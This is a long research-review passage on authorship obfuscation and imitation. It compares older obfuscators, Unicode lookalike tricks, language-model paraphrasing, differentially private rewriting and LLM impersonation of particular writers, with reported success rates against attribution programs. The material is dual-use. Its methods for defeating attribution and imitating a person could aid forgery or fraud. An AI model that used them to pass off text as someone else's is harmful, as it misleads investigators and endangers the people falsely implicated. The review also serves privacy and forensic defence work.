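Effectiveness is twice the verifier's accuracy minus one, so a verifier that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Coverage is lower for a verifier that makes the same mistakes as others, so that near-copies don't count twice. Unambiguity is the share of verifiers, weighted by the other two numbers, that solved the problem before the rewording. Suppose a verifier is 75% accurate and makes mistakes unlike any other's, and the weighted share that solved the problem is 80%. An obfuscator that changes this verifier's answer from right to wrong earns 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. It loses points if its rewording turns a wrong answer into a right one.

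Seven obfuscators entered over the three years. The safest, by Castro and colleagues in 2017, scored about 43% of the 1,093 available points. None of the 44 verifiers had measures against disguise, so an investigator who expected disguise might have done better on the same texts.

One person judged the other two criteria, meaning and readability, by reading three texts from each program. This is thin evidence, although spot checks on other texts gave a similar impression. Four of the seven programs failed on meaning, including the safest. Its output was fairly readable, graded between 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), but did not preserve the author's meaning. This may be the worst combination for a whistleblower, because readers have no reason to suspect that the meaning has changed.

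The programs that preserved meaning did so mostly by changing little. In 2018 Kocher and Savoy used 20 cautious rules, such as replacing "in fact" with "actually" and "very good" with "excellent". Their texts got the best grade for readability, but the method was not among the three safest. It also put some sentences in the wrong order, apparently because of a programming error. The other 2018 entry, by Rahgouy and colleagues, split and joined sentences and replaced words with similar ones. It left one of the three texts almost unchanged and broke nearly every sentence of another in the wrong place. Some of the new wording meant the opposite of the original.

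Potthast and colleagues concluded that obfuscators still either hid the author somewhat but spoiled the text, or preserved the text but hid the author very little. They thought that better programs would have to take more account of context when replacing words. A program that swaps words using a list of synonyms can't distinguish "sentence" meaning a string of words from "sentence" meaning a prison term. Language models are much better suited to replacing words in context because they choose each word based on the words around it.

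### Searching for a disguise

Cautious rules apply the same changes to every text, whether or not they hide the author. Mutant-X, which Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues describe in *A Girl Has No Name* (2019), instead tests its changes against an attribution program as it goes. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It makes many copies of a text, replaces a few words in each with words of similar meaning, and sometimes combines parts of two copies. It then scores each copy on the probability the attribution program assigns to the true author and on how close the copy stays to the original meaning. The best copies go on to the next round, until the program attributes the text to someone else.

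This combines hiding the author's style and preserving the text's meaning into a single number that the search can optimise. But the search measures hiding only against the classifier it has, and Mahmood and colleagues found that the disguise did not carry over well when the investigator used a different kind. Writers rarely know what an investigator will use, so a test overstates the protection if the obfuscator was optimised against the investigator's own classifier.

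Bevendorff, Potthast and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation*, disguised an author's style without depending on one classifier. Their search compares how often character sequences occur in the text and in the author's known writing, and looks for the least damaging edits that make the two differ by a set amount. The edited texts defeated several kinds of verifier, including compression methods like those described earlier. Because the edits have a predictable aim, an investigator can try to reverse them. Bevendorff, Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *On divergence-based author obfuscation*, tested such an attack on their own method and discussed possible remedies.

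### When the investigator expects a disguise

An investigator who knows that people use obfuscators can train an attribution program on the output of this software. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) added texts that obfuscators had reworded to the training data of attribution programs, and the obfuscators' effectiveness fell from 20–30% to 5–10%. The retrained programs were less accurate when the investigator guessed wrongly whether the writer had used an obfuscator, or which one, but they still did at least as well as programs without the extra training.

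An investigator can respond to translation in the same way. Researchers have shown that a program can often guess which software and languages produced a round-trip translation. This doesn't reveal the author, but an investigator could put every candidate's known writing through the same languages and compare the results with the disputed text.

Disguising a text can also leave detectable traces. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) describes a program that judged how smoothly a text read and could usually tell whether an obfuscator had altered it, with an average F1 of 0.87. Word replacements leave phrases that few people would write, and a language model assigns them a low probability. Human disguises may leave traces too. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a test on the original Drexel texts in which a program picked out five of six deceptive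 pieces. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 28 honest ones, and six deceptive pieces are too few to estimate reliably how often it would catch one.

How much it matters that a disguise can be detected depends on the writer. Someone sending an anonymous complaint may not mind if the recipient notices the disguise, as long as the sender's name stays hidden. But a forger's text has to pass as someone else's ordinary writing, so it fails if the disguise is detected.

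### Invisible and lookalike characters

Some tricks seem to avoid the trade-off because they don't change how the text looks. In *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution*, Dilworth (2025) inserts characters that have no width, and in *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "е" looks the same as the Latin "e", but a computer stores it as a different character. A program that counts the word "the" will miss any copy that contains a Cyrillic letter, and its counts of character sequences will also be wrong.

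An analyst can undo both tricks before counting anything by deleting the invisible characters and changing each lookalike back to the ordinary letter. This restores exactly what the author typed. A paraphrase can't be undone this way, because the new sentence doesn't show which words the old one used. Dilworth suggests combining hidden characters with imitation and translation, but after cleaning, only the imitation and translation would still protect the writer. Someone who simply retypes a suspicious document also removes the hidden characters and lookalikes, even without knowing they were there.

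## How well does rewriting by a language model hide a human author?

Rewording a text with a language model usually makes its author harder to identify, and it damages the text far less than older software did. The size of the effect depends at least as much on the method and evidence used to identify the author as on the rewriting. A paraphrase that reduces one verification program to chance accuracy may make little difference to a frontier model that has learned the writer's subjects and opinions, or to an analyst who has twenty of the writer's posts instead of one.

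### A plain request to rewrite

The simplest approach is to ask a model to reword a text so that it hides the author and keeps the meaning. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, tried this on the writing of 25 people: ten Yelp reviewers, ten IMDb film reviewers and five bloggers. For each person, they trained verifiers on hundreds of that person's texts. The strongest verifier, a neural network, had an average F1 of 0.94 on the originals, 0.63 on texts reworded by GPT-4, and 0.50 on texts reworded by Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

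These averages combine very different results for individual authors. After GPT-4's rewriting, the verifiers for three of the ten film reviewers still had an F1 above 0.9, while for two others it had fallen from 0.99 to 0.11 and 0.01. A writer can't tell from the average which group she belongs to. Shokri and colleagues describe the results as bimodal, or clustered at two extremes, though their statistical test clearly supports this only for Llama. They did not measure how well the rewritten texts kept their meaning, so Llama may have hidden authors better simply because it changed the meaning of their texts more.

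Zhang and Zhang tested paraphrasing against SALA, their method in which GPT-4.1 compares articles with the help of computed style measurements. Paraphrasing lowered F1 only from 0.827 to 0.762 when SALA judged whether a particular journalist had written an article. When SALA had to find the author in a database, its top three choices included the right journalist for 15.6% of the original articles and 3.5% of the paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing probably caused this second drop more by disrupting the search than by hiding style. SALA first retrieves 20 likely journalists by keywords and similarity of content. If that step had worked as well as it did for the original articles, three random picks from the 20 would have included the true author about 12% of the time.

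Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rate in *Masks and Mimicry*, where they used language models to attack one accurate verification model. Up to 92% of their attempts to hide an author succeeded, as did up to 78% of their attempts at the separate problem of passing a text off as someone else's. Both figures come from the best of the attacks they tried. Mahmood and colleagues had already found with Mutant-X that a disguise that defeats one classifier may not defeat another, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well these attacks would work on a different kind of verifier.

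A text may also pass through more than one model, each with a different aim. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) had language models hide, mimic and verify the authors of human texts, and measured how these tasks affect one another in a single round and over repeated rounds. They also examined whether details such as the writer's gender and academic background change how well the models do each task and how much privacy the writer loses.

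### Instructions fitted to the writer

A general paraphrase may leave in place the habits that identify a particular writer. Shokri and colleagues therefore worked out which measurable habit, such as the number of dashes or quotation marks, contributed most to each verifier's decisions, and told the model to change that habit as well. The models mostly made the change, but the benefit was small and uneven. On the Yelp reviews, the neural verifier's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.40 with Llama and from 0.50 to 0.48 with GPT-4. Some writers became easier to recognise, including one Yelp reviewer for whom the tailored instruction to Llama raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.49.

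Zhang and Zhang got a larger gain from a similar idea. They had SALA list the features that led it to guess an author, then turned the list into instructions for rewriting. This lowered F1 from 0.827 to 0.561 when there was a suspect, and cut the top-three rate from 15.6% to 1.2% when there was none. They compared embeddings of the original and rewritten texts and report that the content stayed largely the same. But SALA both supplied the features and tested the rewritten texts, so the rewriting could target exactly the habits SALA would look for, an advantage that a real anonymous writer rarely has.

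Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, avoided this problem by designing their rewriter without reference to any classifier that identifies authors. A small language model read a few samples of a person's writing and described the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then reworded that person's texts to suppress those habits. The researchers tested the rewrites against classifiers trained on the original texts of ten bloggers and nine frequent Google reviewers. The table compares this method with two simpler instructions to the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, and with the same method run on another small model, MiniCPM3. Similarity measures how close the rewrite's meaning is to the original's, and identical texts score 1.

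| Version of the text | Blogs: F1 | Blogs: similarity | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Llama, told to write neutrally | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama, with the writer's profile | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| MiniCPM3, with the writer's profile | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

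Asking for a neutral style worked about as well as giving the model a profile of the writer. Khan and colleagues argue that the profile keeps more of the informative content, and a measure that gives extra weight to rare words supports this on the blogs but not on the reviews. The plain paraphrase kept the meaning better than the other two Llama versions on both collections and was worse only in how smoothly it read, though Khan and colleagues describe it as the worst for quality. On the reviews, a profile that covered only length did as well as the full one, with an F1 of 0.19.

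The choice of model mattered more than the profile. Among the four rewrites in each collection, those closer to the original always had a higher F1, meaning the classifier identified their authors more accurately. So what looks like better technique may partly be heavier rewriting, which can lose meaning. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a blogger mentioned "an interesting article on human stupidity", and the rewritten post called it an intriguing piece about "human behavior patterns". The new sentence reads well but drops the blogger's opinion. These were small models, and a stronger one might hide the author as well while keeping more of the meaning.

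### Differential privacy

Each of these results holds only for the opponents that the researchers happened to try. Differential privacy offers a limit that holds against every opponent, including ones that nobody has built yet. A program gets this property by making some of its choices at random, so that its output would have been nearly as likely if the input had been different. For rewriting, take any two possible original texts, x and x′, and any possible output y. The program must satisfy

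P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the original at all, so it reveals nothing about it and is useless. In general, an output can be at most e^ε times as likely under one original as under another, which is about 2.7 times at ε = 1. Whatever an analyst already knows about two candidates, reading the output can't change the odds between them by a factor of more than e^ε.

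The method is hard to apply to writing because privacy budgets add up. In one common design, a language model paraphrases a text one word at a time. At each step it scores every word in its vocabulary. The program limits the scores to a fixed range, called clipping, and then draws a word at random, favoring those with higher scores. A smaller ε makes the draw more even. The best word can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the worst, which is 1.65 times at ε = 1. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, even the best word then has at most about a 1 in 18,000 chance, so the output is gibberish. It also offers little formal privacy, because a hundred words at ε = 1 use a total budget of 100.

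Researchers therefore test much larger budgets. Khan and colleagues used 25, 100 and 250 with DP-Prompt, a method of this kind. Even a budget of 25 allows a likelihood ratio of e^25, or about 72 billion, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Any real protection has to come from the random wording and can only be measured by experiment. The next table includes perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. High values usually mean that the text reads badly.

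| Version of the text | Blogs: F1 | Blogs: similarity | Blogs: perplexity | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 1.00 | 41 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 99 |
| ε = 25 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 8,770 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 221 |
| ε = 100 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 928 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 89 |
| ε = 250 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 905 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 97 |

At ε = 25 the classifier did no better than guessing among the ten bloggers, but the blog posts were unreadable. At ε = 100 the texts kept much more of their meaning, but the classifier still recognised most of the authors. A version of the same method without a privacy mechanism lowered F1 on the blogs to between 0.47 and 0.53, which is better protection than the private version gave at ε = 100. A customer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim of "differentially private rewriting" unless the vendor also states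 the privacy budget, ε.

The random wording also changes the kind of text produced. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (Arnold, 2026) counted 67 grammatical features in 9,691 web documents, from personal blogs to legal terms, before and after two differentially private rewriters processed them with privacy budgets from 10 to 250. Both rewriters removed many personal pronouns, direct questions and expressions of time and place, and personal or persuasive writing moved towards neutral reporting. One of them also cut connectives such as "because" and "although". Losing these words helps hide a writer's habits, but someone complaining about an accident needs to say when, where and why it happened.

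Less noise did not always restore the writer's style. One of Arnold's rewriters used GPT-2, an old model, further trained on a collection of paraphrases. Even at ε = 250, its output stayed well away from the original style, which Arnold attributes to those paraphrases. If so, part of the disguise in such systems comes from training the model on paraphrases rather than from the noise added for privacy.

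Some researchers borrow the structure of differential privacy without its guarantee. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to share students' forum posts with other researchers, who need the posts to sound like students but must not learn which student wrote what. For each post, a model writes five versions from a summary of its content and an outline of its structure. Each version also draws on sample posts by a different set of students who write in a similar way, so no single student's habits can shape more than one version. The program then picks the version whose style is closest to the average of the five, after adding a little random noise.

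Their opponents had other posts by every student and ranked the students by how likely each was to have written the original of a rewritten post. Rewriting made all three opponents less accurate on all three collections. Models trained on the rewritten posts to sort forum questions lost at most 1.8 points of accuracy. DP-Prompt hid students better on the university's own forum posts but kept less of their style, and Li and colleagues had run it without clipping, so it carried no formal guarantee either. In 67% of judgements, human raters said that the new method's version sounded more like the original writer than DP-Prompt's did. Keeping a writer's style is a success for a shared dataset, but a student who feared being recognised might not want it kept.

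### Many texts from one account

Researchers have also trained language models specifically to hide authors. In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) built KiP, a system for online settings with many authors and only a little writing by each. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that kept the meaning, read fluently and differed in style from the author's other texts, as measured by the style embedding LUAR. JAMDEC, another system from 2024, does not use such training. It uses small models to write many versions of a text around its keywords, then filters out the poor ones.

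Like the other methods above, KiP and JAMDEC treat each text separately. But an anonymous account usually contains many texts, and weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose rewriting works so well that each reworded post only doubles the odds on the true author among 10,000 candidates. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and reach 2ⁿ to 9,999 after *n* independent posts.

| Independent posts | Odds on the true author | Probability |
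|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9,999 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 to 9,999 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 to 9,999 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 9,999 | 99% |

In a test on single posts, rewriting would seem to protect the writer almost perfectly, yet twenty posts are enough to identify them. Fewer posts are needed when there are fewer possible authors. If only ten employees could have written a series of complaints, and each complaint doubles the odds in favor of the true author, four complaints raise those odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%.

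Real posts are not independent, so the odds usually grow more slowly than this. If a rewritten post still shows the writer's habit of using numbered lists, the analyst learns nothing new from a numbered list in the next post. Posts about the same subject repeat the same clues, and a model that rewords every post in the same way is likely to leave the same habits in place each time. In the extreme case, where ten posts offer only the same clue, the odds double just once. Counting repeated evidence as new also inflated the raw totals from LambdaG. Personal facts repeat less. If one post mentions Leeds, another beekeeping and another hospital software, each is close to fresh evidence and may much more than double the odds.

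Differential privacy could limit this growth. A rewrite with a total ε of 0.69 can at most double the odds, since e^0.69 is about 2. Ten such rewrites can multiply them by at most 1,024, however the posts are related. But producing readable text takes a total ε far above 0.69 for a whole post.

In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation*, Ma and colleagues measured how fast evidence accumulates in practice. They split the posts from each of 250 Reddit accounts and 250 blogs into two bundles, then tested whether an opponent could match the bundles. With eight undisguised Reddit posts in a bundle, the opponent's first eight choices always included the right account.

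They also proposed a rewriter, AAST, that treats an account's posts as a group. A model reduces each post to a more general statement of its content, then writes several versions of the post from that. The program discards the half whose style is closest to the original. From the rest, it chooses a combination that makes the account's two bundles look less like each other and more like other people's. The table shows how well opponents matched rewritten bundles of 16 posts. The rank score is an average, counting 1 when the right account comes first, a half when it comes second, a third when it comes third, and so on. AUC-ROC measures how well opponents could tell whether two bundles had the same author. The AAST row gives the better result from two versions of AAST on each measure.

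| Rewriter | Reddit: rank score | Blogs: right account in first eight | Reddit: AUC-ROC | Blogs: AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiP | 0.93 | 94% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| JAMDEC | 0.55 | 84% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| AAST | 0.40 | 61% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The rank scores come from LUAR, the program KiP was trained to defeat. Given 16 posts rewritten by KiP, LUAR found the right account almost every time. AAST hid authors better, but not reliably. With one Reddit post rewritten by AAST in each bundle, LUAR ranked the right account in its top eight 2.9% of the time, about the same as guessing among 250 accounts. With 16 rewritten blog posts, it did so 61% of the time.

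AAST has an advantage in this test because it uses a version of LUAR to choose its texts. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried a traditional program that compares character sequences and other countable features of style. On Reddit, this program's AUC-ROC was 0.72 for text rewritten by AAST, 0.84 for KiP and 0.90 for JAMDEC. When they switched off AAST's step for choosing posts as a group, authors became easier to identify and the scores for meaning hardly changed. This step therefore accounts for most of the protection.

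KiP preserves meaning well, partly because it stays close to the original wording, but it sometimes breaks words into fragments. JAMDEC changes the wording more and often repeats itself or loses the main point. AAST kept the central events in the examples that Ma and colleagues inspected, and it scored about 73 out of 100 on an automatic test of whether the rewrite follows from the original. But because AAST makes an account resemble its neighbours, an analyst could link the posts to an innocent user with a similar style, especially in a small group. Ma and colleagues recommend that anyone using the method watch for this.

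### When content gives the writer away

LUAR and the classifiers above learned to recognise authors from samples, whereas the models Desai and colleagues tested work from memory and use everything in a text. For their paraphrasing test, they had Gemini 4 Argon reword each of a set of texts from their main experiment twice, to make the style less identifiable without changing the content. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author, and the researchers averaged the results for the two versions.

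| Kind of text | Model naming the author | Right before rewriting | Right after rewriting | Share of correct names lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by six researchers | Both | 41% | 15–16% | About 60% |
| Signed journal reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% | About a third |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 15% |
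| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

The papers and stories changed least, which fits the clues the models use. A faithful rewrite of a research paper keeps its topic, its experiments and the earlier work it discusses, and a faithful rewrite of a story keeps its plot and characters. A paper's topic reveals less about its reviewer, so identifying a reviewer depends more on wording, which a paraphrase changes. Journal reviews lost a smaller share than the private ones, possibly because some cite the reviewer's own work, and a rewrite that keeps the content keeps the citation. In the main experiment, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 76% of the 106 journal reviews with such a citation. Those reviews supplied about a third of its correct answers on journal reviews.

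The fall from 41% to 15% on private reviews mostly reflects how well Argon disguised two researchers. The two most senior of the six contributors wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews, and Opus 5.5 recognised them in 66% of these. Those reviews account for about 115 of its 164 correct answers on the private set before rewriting. The Reddit figures come from hundreds of users, so they are a better guide to how much a paraphrase helps a typical person who is already at some risk.

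Writers whom the models know well remained easy to name. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, and an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten. Rewriting may also protect less against the newest models. In this experiment, Desai and colleagues tested it against Opus 5.5 and Argon, but did not report results for the stronger Fable 5.2.

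Content cues probably also matter in the other experiments. Khan and colleagues found that a classifier still reached an F1 of about 0.25 on the blogs after their heaviest rewriting, compared with about 0.10 for guessing among ten people. They suspect that subject matter explains some of the remaining signal. A film reviewer who writes only about silent comedies will stay recognisable among ten reviewers after any paraphrase that still mentions the films.

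### Opponents who expect rewriting

Most of these tests favor the writer, because the opponent's classifier has been trained only on ordinary human writing. An adaptive opponent would also train it on reworded samples of each candidate's writing, much as Zhai and colleagues did against the older obfuscators.

Khan and colleagues ran a version of this test on their nine Google reviewers. The original classifier's F1 was 0.77 on untouched reviews and 0.21 on rewritten ones. Retraining it on rewritten reviews raised the second score to 0.35, while guessing among nine people would give about 0.11. Retraining therefore recovered about a quarter of the loss, but the score was still less than half the original. The opponent in this test had an average of about 440 reviews by each candidate and knew exactly how the researchers had rewritten them. An investigator who has guessed the wrong rewriting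 method might gain less from retraining, as Zhai and colleagues found.

The adaptive test had only nine candidates and used a small classifier on one rewritten text at a time. Ma and colleagues pooled texts but leave stronger adaptive opponents to future work. Desai and colleagues' models worked from single texts, without samples of anyone's rewritten prose. A real opponent could combine the strengths of these attacks. An employer with years of e-mails from forty employees could reword the e-mails, train on the results, pool every anonymous complaint and have a frontier model compare what the complaints describe with what each employee knew. None of these studies tested that combination, so their figures are better read as the protection that rewriting gives against a less determined opponent.

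## Can a language model imitate one person well enough to mislead attribution?

A language model can sometimes imitate one person well enough to mislead attribution, but it hides a writer much more reliably. Rewording hides a writer if the result falls anywhere outside that writer's usual range of style, which tends to happen because the model has stylistic habits of its own. Impersonation is harder because the text must fall within the target's range, so the model has to drop its own habits and the original writer's and pick up the target's.

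Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured these ranges by using the style embedding LUAR to compare Amazon reviews. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. A cut-off of 0.26 best separated the two kinds of pair. A reworded review therefore hides its author if it is more than 0.26 from her other reviews, in any direction. To pass as a chosen person's work, it has to be within 0.26 of that person's reviews.

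People imitated each other's writing by hand long before language models. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and then e-mailed her family and friends for almost three years, posing as her. He used semicolons because he had noticed that she often did. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because the two used semicolons in different grammatical roles.

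### Two results that seem to conflict

Alperin and colleagues report that up to 78% of their impersonations succeeded, while Zeng and Nini found that imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly failed.

Alperin and colleagues picked the five most prolific authors in a fan-fiction collection and had language models reword other people's stories in each one's style. They paired each reworded story with one by the target author and gave the pair to BigBird, a neural network that had outperformed several others at judging whether two texts share an author. They used only pairs that BigBird had correctly judged to be by different authors before the rewording, and counted a success when its answer changed to "same author".

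The 78% is close to the best result for a single target. On average, Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, succeeded 50% of the time, and the larger Mixtral 55%. Success varied widely by target and method. GPT-2 trained on the target's stories succeeded 77% of the time for one author and 11% for another, while Mistral's rates for the same two were 42% and 48%.

Some of the imitations also changed the story. In one original, Chix's wings knock a man down as he gets up. In GPT-2's version, Chix falls over instead, and Mistral's version switches to the first person and adds "Holy crap". A "same author" verdict on such a text counts as a success, although the target's friends might not believe the target wrote it.

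Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to reword a text by somebody else in that person's style. They tried four kinds of instruction, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. They then tested the results with six verification methods, including LambdaG, the impostors method and LUAR, and calibrated each method's scores into likelihood ratios. Most of the ratios favoured a different author over the person being imitated, and the elaborate instructions worked no better than the single sentence.

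| | Alperin and colleagues | Zeng and Nini |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating model | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral | GPT-4o |
| Kind of text | Fan fiction | E-mails, text messages, tweets |
| Target's writing given to the model | Four to eight stories, cut to about 260 words each | Varied; about 2,000 words or parts of words for tweets |
| Verifiers | One neural network | Six methods, three of them neural networks |
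| What the verifier compared | One short text with another | One text with the target's known writing |
| Success | The answer changes to "same author" | The likelihood ratio favours the target |
| Result | 50–55% on average | Most ratios favour a different author |

The strength of the imitating model can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o is much stronger than Mistral 7B and did worse. The models received roughly similar amounts of the target's writing. Special training doesn't explain the gap either, since Mistral had none and on average beat the version of GPT-2 that had it.

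The verifier is a more likely explanation. One of Zeng and Nini's six methods, a neural network called AdHominem, gave the imitations ratios close to neutral, while another network, STAR, firmly rejected the same texts. A program that must answer yes or no will accept perhaps about half of the imitations if their scores fall near its dividing line. BigBird accepted roughly that share, so the two studies may agree more than their main results suggest. But neither study ran the other's verifier, so this is a guess.

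BigBird also had less evidence. It compared one text of about 260 words with another, while Zeng and Nini's methods could use a larger sample of the target's writing. BigBird did have the advantage that its training data included other stories by the same authors.

The number of successful imitations also depends on the cut-off. Alperin and colleagues set BigBird's at 0.29, the score where its two kinds of error were equally common. With a stricter cut-off, fewer imitations would pass. Alperin and colleagues also report no control in which a model reworded the stories without imitating a particular author. Some pairs must have started close to the cut-off, and almost any rewording could have pushed a few of those over it.

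Zeng and Nini's result also has weaknesses. They used one source text for each kind of writing, so the imitations within a group all had the same content. Their main results are averages, which can be firmly negative even if some individual imitations pass. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected slightly fewer imitations than ordinary texts by other people. Zeng and Nini describe their attacker as entry-level, and someone who could check drafts against a verifier and keep revising might do better.

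### Why some verifiers find imitations easier to reject

LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected real texts by the wrong person. On e-mails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations. But an increase that large was possible only because LUAR rejected at most 59% of real e-mails by the wrong person, which means it wrongly matched at least four in ten.

Zeng and Nini suggest an explanation. In all three kinds of writing, GPT-4o's imitations used a wider range of words and contained less repetition than the target's own writing. People reuse favourite phrases, and a method that looks for those phrases finds too few of them in the imitation. The neural networks may also be detecting signs of machine writing in general. If so, they might lose their advantage against a model that wrote more plainly.

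### Newer models and copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara ran a similar test on six models current in January 2026. They gave each model three reviews by one Amazon reviewer, totaling about 2,100 words, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its distance from the real reviews was below the 0.26 cut-off.

| Model | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
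| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did best largely by copying. On average, nearly four sentences in each of its reviews matched the samples exactly, even when the instructions forbade copying. When the researchers compared two sets of three real reviews by the same person, they found fewer than one such match per reviewer. In other places Gemini changed only a word or two, as when it replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Most of the other models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers themselves did.

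Two features of the test made it easier for imitations to pass. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent reviewers out of 2,144, and even among these, the more alike a person's reviews were, the closer most models came to imitating them. The cut-off was also loose. On average, a chosen reviewer's own reviews were only 0.13 apart, but an imitation about twice as far away, at 0.25, would still pass. A cut-off fitted to each person would reject more imitations.

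The link with consistency is bad news for forensic work, because people who always write the same way are the easiest to identify by style and apparently also the easiest to imitate. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

### Imitating someone from memory

These experiments supplied samples of the target's writing. Alperin and colleagues left celebrities' tweets out of their impersonation test because a model might already have learned how celebrities write. Desai and colleagues tested this possibility. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a community, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then gave each comment to Opus 5.5 without the username and asked who had written it. The table shows how often the model named the target for at least one of the two comments. The table groups the 565 accounts by whether the model had rated them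 as familiar and whether it could identify them from their real comments.

| | Identified from real comments | Not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Rated familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not rated familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

By its own judgement, the model could imitate many of the people it could already recognise, but hardly anyone else. One success in two tries counted as a successful imitation, so the success rate for single comments in the best group was between 22% and 45%.

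The main weakness is that the same model wrote the comments and judged them. If Opus 5.5 associates a username with complaints about one programming language and a habit of ending comments with a question, it will put both into the imitation and then recognise them, even if the real person rarely does either. The result therefore shows that the model's picture of a person is consistent, but not that it is accurate. A different model, a verifier such as LambdaG or someone who knows the user would be a better judge.

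The judging question also assumed a human author, so it didn't prompt the model to consider whether a machine had written the comment. The model may have named some targets based on the comment's subject rather than its style.

Even so, the result matters for people who post a lot under one name, because a forger may be able to imitate them without collecting any samples. People whom the models can't imitate without samples are safer, but someone who has their e-mails can still supply those e-mails as samples.

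### What a style match is worth if someone may have forged it

The usual likelihood ratio assumes that if the suspect didn't write the text, whoever did was writing in their own style. If someone may have imitated the suspect, a style match is much weaker evidence that the suspect wrote it.

Suppose an employer receives a threatening letter. The starting probabilities in the table are invented, and the chance that an imitation matches is close to Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate.

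| Who wrote the letter | Before the analysis | Chance of a style match | After a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 45% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Someone else, in their own style | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Someone imitating the suspect | 10% | 33% | 7.5% |

An analyst who ignored the third row would start from even odds and conclude that the suspect was 99% likely to have written the letter. With the third row, the chance that he is innocent is 8.5%, about eight times what that analyst would calculate. Most of the 8.5% comes from the possibility of a forger, so a better style program that was just as easy to fool would not reduce it much.

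A separate check for machine writing would reduce the chance that a forger used a language model. If a detector caught 80% of imitations and judged this letter human, that chance would fall from 7.5% to under 2%. The 80% figure is plausible but uncertain. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised machine prose in 97% of texts that a model had written outright and in 81% of human texts that a model had reworded, some of them very lightly. None of these texts imitated a particular person. Gupta and Ishihara trained a simple program on word counts to tell human reviews from those by their six models. It recognised over 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of those by Gemini, the best imitator, even though it had trained on Gemini's imitations. Gemini's reviews were the hardest to detect, and the program mistook them for human reviews more often than for those of any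 other model.

If the detector classifies the letter as machine-written, the suspect isn't cleared, because he may have used a chatbot himself. But the analyst can no longer assume that the wording reflects the suspect's unconscious habits, so the style match should count for much less, and the case has to rest on other evidence, such as who sent the letter.

If an anonymous letter contains several of a suspect's exact sentences, Gupta and Ishihara's experiment means they could just as well suggest a forger working from his old writing, though an analyst would normally see them as strong evidence against him. It helps to know how often the suspect repeats whole sentences, and who else could have read his writing.

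A forger may not need to pass a verifier. If an employer uses a program that must attribute a letter to one of ten employees, a forged letter only has to resemble the target's writing more than the other nine employees'. A poor imitation might do that, which is another reason to let the program answer "none of these". Fraud is easier still, because a finance clerk who receives a payment request is unlikely to run it through any program. Gupta and Ishihara think imitations too weak to pass verification may still fool ordinary readers, though neither they nor Zeng and Nini tested this on people.

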